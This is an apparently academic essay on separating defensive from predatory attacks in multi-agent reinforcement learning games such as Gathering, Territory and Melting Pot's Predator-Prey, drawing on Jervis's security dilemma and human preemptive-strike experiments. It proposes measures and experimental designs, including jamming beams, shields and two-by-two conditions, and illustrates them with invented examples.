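Researchers usually summarize conflict in these games with a single number, such as the beam-use rate (shots fired per step with both agents in play) or the peace score (the average number of agents in play). These numbers don't record what the rival was doing when each shot was fired. In an invented example, agents A and B each play a 750-step match of Gathering against a different rival. In each match, both players are in play for 500 steps, and there are ten removals of 25 steps. A and B each fire 40 shots, for a beam-use rate of 0.08. Their rivals spend the same number of steps in the line of fire. The table sorts the shots by what the rival was doing at the time.

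| What the rival was doing | Steps in the line of fire | Shots by A | Shots by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had hit the agent in the last 50 steps | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Walking towards the agent | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| Gathering apples | 100 | 4 | 18 |
| Facing away or leaving | 50 | 3 | 13 |
| Not in the line of fire | – | 2 | 2 |

A and B used the beam at the same rate, firing 40 shots each. A looks like a defender because 31 of its shots followed a hit or an approach, while B looks like a predator because 31 of its shots were aimed at a rival that was gathering or facing away.

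The peace scores are also identical, at about 1.67 players. In A's match, each player removed the other five times. In B's match, B removed its rival ten times and was never removed itself. The peace formula adds up the steps that agents spend out of the game, regardless of who removed them. Each player's apple count would show that B had the patch to itself for 250 steps, but a defender with excellent aim could have the same advantage.

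Even the sorted shots are easy to misread. B seems to prefer shooting at gatherers because its rival was gathering for half of the time it spent in the line of fire. B fired on 18% of those gathering steps, compared with 15% of the steps after a hit, 13% when the rival approached and 26% when it faced away. Three shots in 20 steps are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, so this match gives little reason to think that B treats the four situations differently. A did treat situations differently, firing on 90% of the steps after a hit and 4% of the steps when the rival was gathering.

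B is therefore better described as ignoring threat than as targeting harmless agents. That would fit either a predator that gains equally from every removal or an agent that fires out of habit at anything in range.

Vinitsky and colleagues also found, in real training runs, that the total number of zaps can hide changes in behaviour. Groups whose agents had the classifier earned more than ordinary learners, both in the berry game Allelopathic Harvest and in a game about cleaning up pollution. To check whether the agents had simply avoided the penalties for being zapped, Vinitsky and colleagues counted the zaps. The total was about the same in the berry game and higher in the cleaning game, so they concluded that the improvement must have come from changes in how the agents used their zaps.

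### Recording the circumstances of each shot

Vinitsky and colleagues' definitions are a better starting point. They count a sanctioning opportunity whenever one agent has another within range, and record whether the first agent zaps. Dividing zaps by opportunities largely corrects for crowding, since an agent that meets more rivals also has more opportunities to zap. The researcher can then work out how the chance of a zap depends on the circumstances.

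To measure who fires first, a researcher has to decide when one fight ends and the next begins. If a fight ends after 20 quiet steps, a Gathering agent that is removed for 25 steps and shoots its attacker on returning counts as starting a new fight. With a limit of 50 steps, the same shot counts as a reply. Even with a sensible limit, the measure treats a pre-emptive shot as aggression, although an agent that expects an attack has good reason to fire first. An agent may also start a fight by accident, and when two agents that fire indiscriminately meet, each will fire first about half the time.

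Some worlds make it easy to record what the target of an attack was doing. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and usually turns pale again after eating. Vinitsky and colleagues used these colours to compare how likely agents were to be zapped when planting the group's main colour and when living off the others' work. The comparison shows which behaviour the zaps discourage, but not whether an agent zaps a freeloader to punish it or to get rid of a competitor. Their classifiers could also predict zaps accurately from a single image taken just before. They suggest that the agents' early rule was probably simple, such as zapping players of a certain colour or any player that might compete for a visible berry. Either rule would make the zaps predictable, but only the second is clearly about food.

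In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour, so an observer can tell at the moment of a zap whether the target had broken a rule. An agent loses points by zapping an unmarked neighbour but gains a net 15 by zapping a marked one, and the marked agent loses 35. Even a perfect record of the target's conduct wouldn't establish the zapper's motive, since an agent that cared only about points would punish the same targets as one that cared about the rule.

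An attack on a harmless agent is also ambiguous, because it may not be an attempt to take what the target has. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) discusses "unjust" punishment, in which agents punish those who cooperate. Where agents choose partners by reputation, one agent may punish another to damage the other's reputation and become the more attractive partner.

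A rival's behaviour just before a shot can also be hard to classify. When an agent stands next to the apples, a rival walking towards the food takes the same path as one walking towards the agent. In the invented table, some of A's 13 shots at an approaching rival could be attempts to keep it from eating.

In Territory, paint shows whose ground an attack happened on, so a researcher can record whether each zap took place beside the attacker's walls, the target's or unclaimed grey ones. The commons game has no owners, so the nearest substitute is the area where an agent has spent most of its time. Perolat and colleagues already measured how widely agents roamed, so a researcher would only need to add the position of each shot.

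Shots that a player fires on its own ground look defensive, so a player that seized its neighbour's room a hundred steps ago and now shoots anyone who enters will appear to be defending its home. Recording who owned the walls when a fight began would catch recent conquests but not old ones. Conversely, a defender that chases an invader back to the invader's room will look like a predator, because its last shot lands on the invader's ground. The researcher also has to count shots at walls separately, since the same beam destroys walls and knocks out players.

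A defensive agent should fire less once a rival stops attacking, as a good defender should among Melting Pot's idle bots. But the threat from a rival and the gain from attacking it often end together. In Gathering, a rival that leaves the patch can no longer easily shoot the agent, and it has also stopped eating, so a predator would have less reason to fire too. Defence and predation are easier to tell apart when the rival stays and eats but has not fired for a long time, though such moments may be rare if the agents fight whenever they meet. Even then, a defender that remembers earlier attacks may keep firing out of caution, and the agents in Gathering, which see only the present moment, can't tell that a rival hasn't fired for a hundred steps.

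All four measures become harder to interpret if a researcher pools shots from different stages of training. Vinitsky and colleagues expect agents in their two games to shirk early in training because too few others are working, and later because they can live off the others' work. The same refusal to work would come from fear early on and from greed later. Attacks may change in the same way, so an average over all of training could show a mixture of motives that no agent had at any stage.

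### The features and where they occur

The table shows how each feature affects the two motives, defined as T − R and P − S, and lists the main worlds that have it.

| Feature | Which motive it raises | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| One beam for attack and defence | Greed, because even a defensive shot clears the way to food | Gathering, commons game, Territory, Allelopathic Harvest |
| Scarce food | Greed directly, and the expected danger through rivals that learn to attack | Gathering; the commons game, where agents cause the scarcity; Territory once players have claimed every wall |
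| Long removal | Both when food is scarce, mainly fear when it is plentiful | Gathering, commons game; permanent in Territory |
| Killing that also robs | Greed most, and fear to a lesser extent | Language-model Sugarscape; partly Territory, where a removed player's walls become free |
| Regrowth that depends on the apples left | Greed, because removing any harvester protects the supply | Commons game, Commons Harvest |
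| Crowding | Neither; it adds encounters and accidental hits | Commons game, Territory's open map, Allelopathic Harvest |
| Difficult aiming | Neither; it lowers the value of the beam for both purposes | Gathering, commons game, most Melting Pot worlds with a beam |
| Narrow view, and rivals that look alike | Neither directly; it spreads fear of one attacker to harmless rivals | Commons game; Territory has the narrow view but gives players different colours |
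| Violent or peaceful company in training | Neither in the test itself; it carries over habits from either motive | Melting Pot tests, including Territory and Commons Harvest |

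## Which features of a world tell defence and predation apart?

In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis argues that two conditions decide whether a frightened state has to behave like an aggressor. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that taking a neighbour's land is easier than protecting one's own. The other is whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those that threaten its neighbours. Combining the two conditions gives four kinds of world, and a grid world can resemble any of them.

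| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Same tools for both | Frightened states strike first, like aggressors. On the grid: one beam, long removals, an open map | Some danger, but states can feel safe with modest arms. On the grid: one beam, rooms with a single entrance |
| Different tools | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still succeed. On the grid: a costly shield as well as a strong beam | Little to fear and little to conquer. On the grid: a cheap shield and safe home ground |

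According to Jervis, Europe before the First World War resembled the top-left world. Statesmen thought that whoever moved first would win quickly, and they saw little difference between preparing to defend and preparing to attack. Jervis calls it partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war to expand or to protect its position, since war looked like the best way to do both. Similarly, when apples are scarce in Gathering, tagging a rival can both protect an agent's supply and let it take more.

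### Making attack weaker or stronger

Most of a beam's settings affect how many steps an agent needs to remove a rival. A longer or wider beam shortens that time, and requiring more hits lengthens it. In the illustrative Gathering example at a supply of 0.2 apples a step, the greed and fear motives are both

0.2 × (N − a)

apples, where N is the removal time in steps and a is the number of steps an attacker needs to land its hits. With N = 25 and a = 8, both are 3.4. Changing the beam's range, its accuracy or the number of hits moves both motives by the same amount, so it can't show which of them drives the agents.

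The balance between N and a matters more than either number alone. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses a small two-player game, CleanUp-lite, in which a zap reaches two squares, succeeds 90% of the time and freezes the victim for five steps. In the Gathering example, a five-step removal would give both motives a value of −0.6 if aiming took eight steps. If the agent stood beside its rival and needed just over one step per hit, both values would be about 0.8.

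In Territory, requiring more hits affects the motives for defence and predation differently. Suppose two players take turns shooting and each shot hits half the time. Whoever shoots first wins 67% of the time if one hit is enough, and 59% if it takes two. Suppose each player also expects 100 points from its own walls and could capture walls worth 60 points more.

| Hits needed | First shooter wins | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
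|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 59% | −5.2 | 14.8 |

Under the two-hit rule, no player gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, but a player that expects an attack still does better by shooting. If agents keep attacking, profit from peaceful neighbours isn't a good explanation. This result depends on the victim being able to shoot back between hits. In the version of Territory where the first hit freezes the victim, the shooter can land the second hit with little risk, and the first shooter's advantage returns to about 67%.

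### Giving a defender something else to do

Suppose an agent in Gathering had, besides its beam, a shield that took one step to raise and blocked every hit for the next seven. Against a constant attacker at a supply of 0.2, an agent that kept renewing its shield would gather at least 5.8 apples in 66 steps, compared with 5 if it fought back and 1.6 if it did neither. A frightened agent would then have a reason to raise its shield instead of firing, so firing would be better evidence of greed than it is without the shield.

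The shield would have to stop its owner from firing, or a predator could use it as cover. Jervis makes the same point about bulletproof vests, which are as useful to criminals as to the police. He also describes a German foreign minister who expected in 1936 that once Germany fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would rethink their policies, because France could no longer enter Germany to help them.

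Another option is a weapon that works only for defence. Jervis recounts that Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. A beam that fired only backwards would help a fleeing agent. But Gathering agents can step in any direction without turning, so a hunter could walk backwards towards its victim and fire.

Restricting where a beam works is more promising. For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon, such as a fortress, keeps others out of a state's territory but can't be used to invade theirs. A beam that worked only near its owner's home patch would be the equivalent. A short beam has some of the same effect. If patches lie ten squares apart, an agent with the three-square beam of HarvestPatch can protect its own patch but has to walk to its neighbour's to attack. With a 20-square beam it could do both from home, and an observer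 could infer little about its motive from its position.

Where a map has entrances, an agent's position also helps show whether it is defending or preying on others. In the Commons Harvest map where two agents have to guard a room together, a zapped agent never reappears inside the room, according to *Melting Pot 2.0*. It has to return through a corridor, past a narrow point where an agent inside can easily zap it. Zapping down the corridor keeps an intruder out. Zapping the partner inside the room would leave more apples for the shooter, but it would also leave an entrance unguarded, so distrust may explain it better than greed. The designers describe one set of bots on this map as harvesting sustainably but lacking trust, although the only difference in behaviour they mention is that these bots zap much more.

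### People with a shield

Psychologists have offered people a choice of this kind in the preemptive strike game. Two strangers each receive some money and have a short time in which either can press a red button. If neither presses it, they keep everything. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes a version in which each starts with 1,500 yen. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press.

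Pressing never earns money, so the greed motive is −100 yen. If each player is equally likely to be faster when both press, the fear motive is 450 yen. Pressing is then worthwhile for a player who thinks the other is more than 18% likely to press. The game is a Stag Hunt, and its greed motive is negative by design.

Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, had 140 students play the game for coins that the students exchanged for money. When both players had a red button, 57% pressed it, compared with 32% when only the participant had one. Liu and colleagues report corresponding figures of 50% and 4% from the game's original study.

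The 32% is hard to explain by fear or greed, because these students paid to harm someone who couldn't harm them. *Intergroup Biases* suggests spite as one possible motive, since an attacker ends up richer than its victim. Confusion is another possible explanation. The instructions told players to protect their capital, and some who faced an unarmed partner reported worrying that it would press a button it didn't have. Their average worry was 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.9 among players whose partner was armed. Liu and colleagues had already excluded 11 people who had misread or misunderstood the rules.

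The students then played again with an additional blue button, which cost each player 10 coins and prevented any further attack. Pressing red also cost the presser 10 coins but took 100 from the other player.

| Partner | Red only: pressed red | Red and blue: pressed red | Pressed blue | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a red button | 57% | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| Has no red button | 32% | 17% | 11% | 72% |

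When the partner was armed, about as many people pressed some button in the second game (59%) as had pressed red in the first, but most of them now chose blue, which did little harm. This is good evidence that most of the earlier attacks were defensive, but it isn't conclusive, because everyone played the red-only game first and people with a harmless partner also pressed red less often in the second game. *War or Peace?* reports a similar result for American, Chinese and Japanese participants, with a majority in each country switching from red to blue. Only 15% of the Chinese participants kept pressing red against a Japanese partner, and 24% of the Japanese did so against a Chinese one.

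Disarming a rival removes the threat that it will strike first, but weakening it does not. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, expected people to attack most when they faced a group, but the attack rate was highest when a group of three faced one person. One possible reason they discuss is the threat that arises when one side's attacks are more effective than the other's. A weak player may expect the strong one to attack and therefore strike first, which would give the strong player a reason to fear the weak one.

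### Disarming the rival and making attack worthless

A disarmed rival is no longer a threat, but an agent still gains by removing it. An experimenter could disarm the rival in Gathering by letting its beam fire without effect. If the rival had no beam at all, it would spend more time eating, so an agent would gain more by removing it.

Removing the gain from attack is harder, because a shot must still work as defence. One way is to replace the measured agent's beam with one that disables the rival's beam for 25 steps but leaves the rival in place. The rival keeps eating, so a hit makes the agent safer but gains it no extra apples. The table compares the two beams at a supply of 0.2, under the same assumptions as before.

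| Measured agent's beam | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the rival | 6.6 | 10 | 1.6 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Jams the rival's beam | 6.6 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | −1.6 | 0.9 |

The fear motive falls from 3.4 to 0.9 because, in the ordinary game, most of the benefit of fighting back comes from the apples the agent eats while its rival is away. The remaining 0.9 is the value of protection alone. With the jamming beam, removal time also becomes a useful setting. If removals and jams both last 100 steps, the fear motive rises to 8.4 and greed stays at −1.6.

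A fee for attacking is simpler but less reliable. In the Gathering example, an agent removes a peaceful rival twice in the time that two fighters remove each other once, so it is charged twice. A fee of two apples per removal would reduce greed to −0.6 but leave fear at 1.4, whereas a fee above 3.4 would eliminate both motives. The experimenter would therefore have to know the payoffs before choosing the fee. In the Cleanup game that Gallego used, the fee for the penalty beam is one point, which is small compared with the harm to the target, which loses 50 points and is removed for 25 steps.

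Fines don't separate defence from predation either. According to Perolat and colleagues, participants in earlier experiments on shared resources could pay to reduce another person's score. A fine doesn't stop its target from attacking, so a frightened agent has little use for it except as a deterrent. In the Civilization Game, Long set a separate bonus for invading and penalty for being invaded, but the game has the same weakness because invading a neighbour doesn't prevent it from invading back.

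The change has to apply only to the measured agent. If both agents had jamming beams, neither would gain by attacking, and neither would lose apples by being hit, since a jammed agent goes on eating. Firing would only waste steps, whatever an agent expected the other to do, so two agents that learned under these rules would probably not attack each other. The experimenter might then conclude that all the earlier attacks had been predatory, although the change had removed the threat as well as the gain.

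The rival therefore needs an ordinary beam and a reason to use it. The simplest solution is to train rivals in the ordinary game, freeze their policies and use the same ones in every condition. Several rivals would be better than one, because an agent trained against a single frozen policy may learn to exploit its quirks.

### A two-by-two example

Combining the two changes gives four conditions. The rates below are invented, and each is the share of steps on which an agent fires when its rival is in range.

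| | Rival disarmed | Rival armed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack brings no gain | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Attack brings a gain | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The 0.02 comes from accidents, habit or anything else that is neither fear nor greed. Adding the gain alone raises the rate by 0.18, and adding the threat alone raises it by 0.10. With both present the rate is 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.30, so in this example each motive adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If the experimenter had removed the gain for both agents and the rate had fallen to 0.02, the experimenter would have attributed 0.28 to greed, including the 0.10 that comes from the threat.

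Now suppose the rate with both motives is 0.45. The extra 0.15 is attacks that happen only when an agent has both something to gain and something to fear. These attacks can't be correctly divided between the motives, because removing either one would prevent them. Starting from the ordinary game, disarming the rival lowers the rate by 0.25 and removing the gain lowers it by 0.33. The two reductions add up to 0.58, more than the total rate. An experimenter who made only one of these changes would overstate the motive it removed.

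The jamming beam may help explain such an excess. When attacking increases reward, an agent that shoots a dangerous rival gains both safety and apples, so even the fear motive is larger than it would be from protection alone.

Whether 0.45 counts as an excess also depends on the statistical model. Adding rates is one option, but researchers often use logistic regression, which multiplies odds. On that model, the first three rates predict a joint rate of about 0.63, so 0.45 would look as if the motives overlapped. The raw rates are easier to interpret here because the question is how many attacks would stop if a motive were absent, but researchers should report all four rates so that readers can do either calculation.

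The experimenter also needs enough training runs, because agents that start with different random seeds can end up behaving differently. Suppose the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08 and there are five runs per condition. The effect of greed alone, 0.18, would be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, but the effect of fear alone and the extra 0.15 would each be only about two. Counting thousands of shots within each run wouldn't help, because an agent's shots all come from the same learned policy.

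A low attack rate in the threat-only condition can also mean that agents avoid threats instead of attacking them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that forage in a world with predators. After losing the ability to damage predators, the agents moved in much the same way and survived for about as long. The paper concludes that they had mainly learned to evade predators, not to fight them. In the two-by-two example, an agent that ran away from every armed rival would have a low attack rate even though it was responding to the threat. Recording how far agents keep from armed and unarmed rivals would reveal this response.

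### Retraining agents or testing trained ones

An experimenter can fill in the table by retraining agents in each of the four conditions, or by testing agents trained in the ordinary game in all four without further learning.

Retraining shows which incentives are enough to teach an agent to attack in that world. It is weaker evidence about agents that learned under other rules. For example, new agents trained in the threat-only condition might learn to evade, while agents trained in the ordinary game might still fight.

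Testing trained agents shows what their attacks depend on. Suppose agents retrained with unarmed rivals fire at a rate of 0.20, but agents trained with armed rivals fire at only 0.05 once those rivals stop shooting. Gain would then be enough to teach an agent to attack, but the agents trained with armed rivals would have learned to fire mainly when shot at.

Transfer testing is a poor way to measure greed because an agent with frozen estimates still values a shot as highly as it did in training, even if the shot no longer brings any apples. If it were given the jamming beam, it would probably keep firing whatever its original motive. It might even fire more shots in total, because each hit would leave its rival in place. Testing for fear has a similar problem if an unarmed rival looks exactly like an armed one.

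A third method combines the advantages of both. The experimenter could mark unarmed rivals with a colour, show each agent which kind of beam it has, and train it on a random mixture of the four conditions. The agent could then learn what the signs mean, and comparing its shots across conditions would show how it uses them. With language-model agents, the experimenter can put the same facts in the instructions. In Sugarscape, for example, an experimenter could tell one agent that killing brings it no energy and tell its neighbour the opposite, provided the simulator followed these rules.

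A mixed design is also limited because it shows how an agent behaves when it knows whether there is a threat or a gain, while agents in the ordinary game have to act without knowing. An agent that never fires at a rival marked as unarmed may still shoot an unmarked one as a precaution.

### What researchers have varied

A search found no experiments with learning agents that combined the two changes, and none that gave agents a shield or a beam that worked only at home. Perolat and colleagues come closest. They ran one armed agent among eleven unarmed ones, which corresponds to the gain-only condition, and twelve armed agents together, which corresponds to the condition with both motives. However, without the lone armed agent's firing rate, the two runs can't fill in their half of the table. Their maps with different walls changed how easy it was to keep others out, but every agent on those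 maps could both gain from attacking and be harmed by others' attacks.

Nobody can gain money by attacking in the preemptive strike game, so it tests defence without predation in people. Liu and colleagues found attack rates of 32% when players had neither motive and 57% when there was only a threat. These rates can't be compared with Perolat and colleagues' runs, because a student making a single decision is too different from agents learning by trial and error over thousands of episodes.

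The missing experiments could use existing kinds of software. In CleanUp-lite, the zap's reach, its chance of success and the length of the freeze are each a single number, and giving two players different numbers would be a small change. Guo and colleagues already generate worlds from tens of millions of combinations of rules covering tools, rewards and regrowth, and they keep each combination fixed for five trials so that agents can work it out. Researchers could add rules about who can shoot and what a shot does, to test whether agents can discover that a neighbour is harmless and whether they then stop attacking it.

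### Predators, prey and safe ground

Predator-Prey, a group of four Melting Pot games, already separates defence from attack for some of its players. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, predators earn reward by eating prey, and prey earn reward by eating apples and acorns. Prey have no weapon, but they can hide in tall grass that predators can't enter, although a predator can reach one square over the edge. Prey can also protect each other by staying close together. A predator's attempt to eat one fails if the other prey within three squares, not counting any that are busy with an acorn, outnumber the predators there.

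These rules make the prey's defence harmless and easy to recognize. An acorn is worth 18 points, but a prey can't move while eating it, so cautious prey carry acorns to the grass first. Suppose the detour takes 20 steps, the prey would otherwise earn 0.1 points a step, and a prey that is eaten loses the acorn and 200 steps of income. The prey gives up 2 points by taking the detour and loses 38 if it is eaten, so carrying the acorn is worthwhile if the chance of an attack in the open is above about 5%. The share of acorns that prey carry to safety would therefore measure how dangerous they have learned the field to be, without anyone having to judge whether a shot was defensive.

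A researcher could test this by making the predators unable to eat and retraining the prey. The existing maps don't provide a clean comparison. Random Forest, for example, has no patch of grass large enough to be fully safe, but it also has no apples, so either could explain a difference in how its prey behave.

Because the roles decide who hunts whom, the question of motive doesn't arise in most of the game. There is no need to ask whether a predator eats prey out of fear, and prey never get the chance to strike first.

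It is also hard to tell defence from predation when predators eat one another. They earn nothing for it, and the designers suggest that a predator may do it to remove a competitor for prey. But a predator that is eaten loses 200 steps, so it may be eating a rival in defence. Rivals can also help each other hunt. If the attacking predator counts towards the total, two predators together can eat a prey with two companions nearby, but one alone can't. In a game where prey have to pass a narrow exit to reach food, the designers advise predators not to eat each other, because more prey would escape with fewer hunters at the exit.

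Here a researcher could separate fear from greed by changing what the rival predator is able to eat.

| The rival can eat | Competitor for prey? | Threat to the measured predator? |
|---|---|---|
| Prey and predators | Yes | Yes |
| Only prey | Yes | No |
| Only predators | No | Yes |
| Nothing | No | No |

The rival that eats only predators would need a policy trained in the ordinary game, because a newly trained one would earn no reward and so would not learn to hunt. The measured predator would also need some way to tell the four rivals apart, or many episodes with each. Melting Pot scores predators by reward, and eating a rival earns none, so the researcher would have to count eaten rivals separately.
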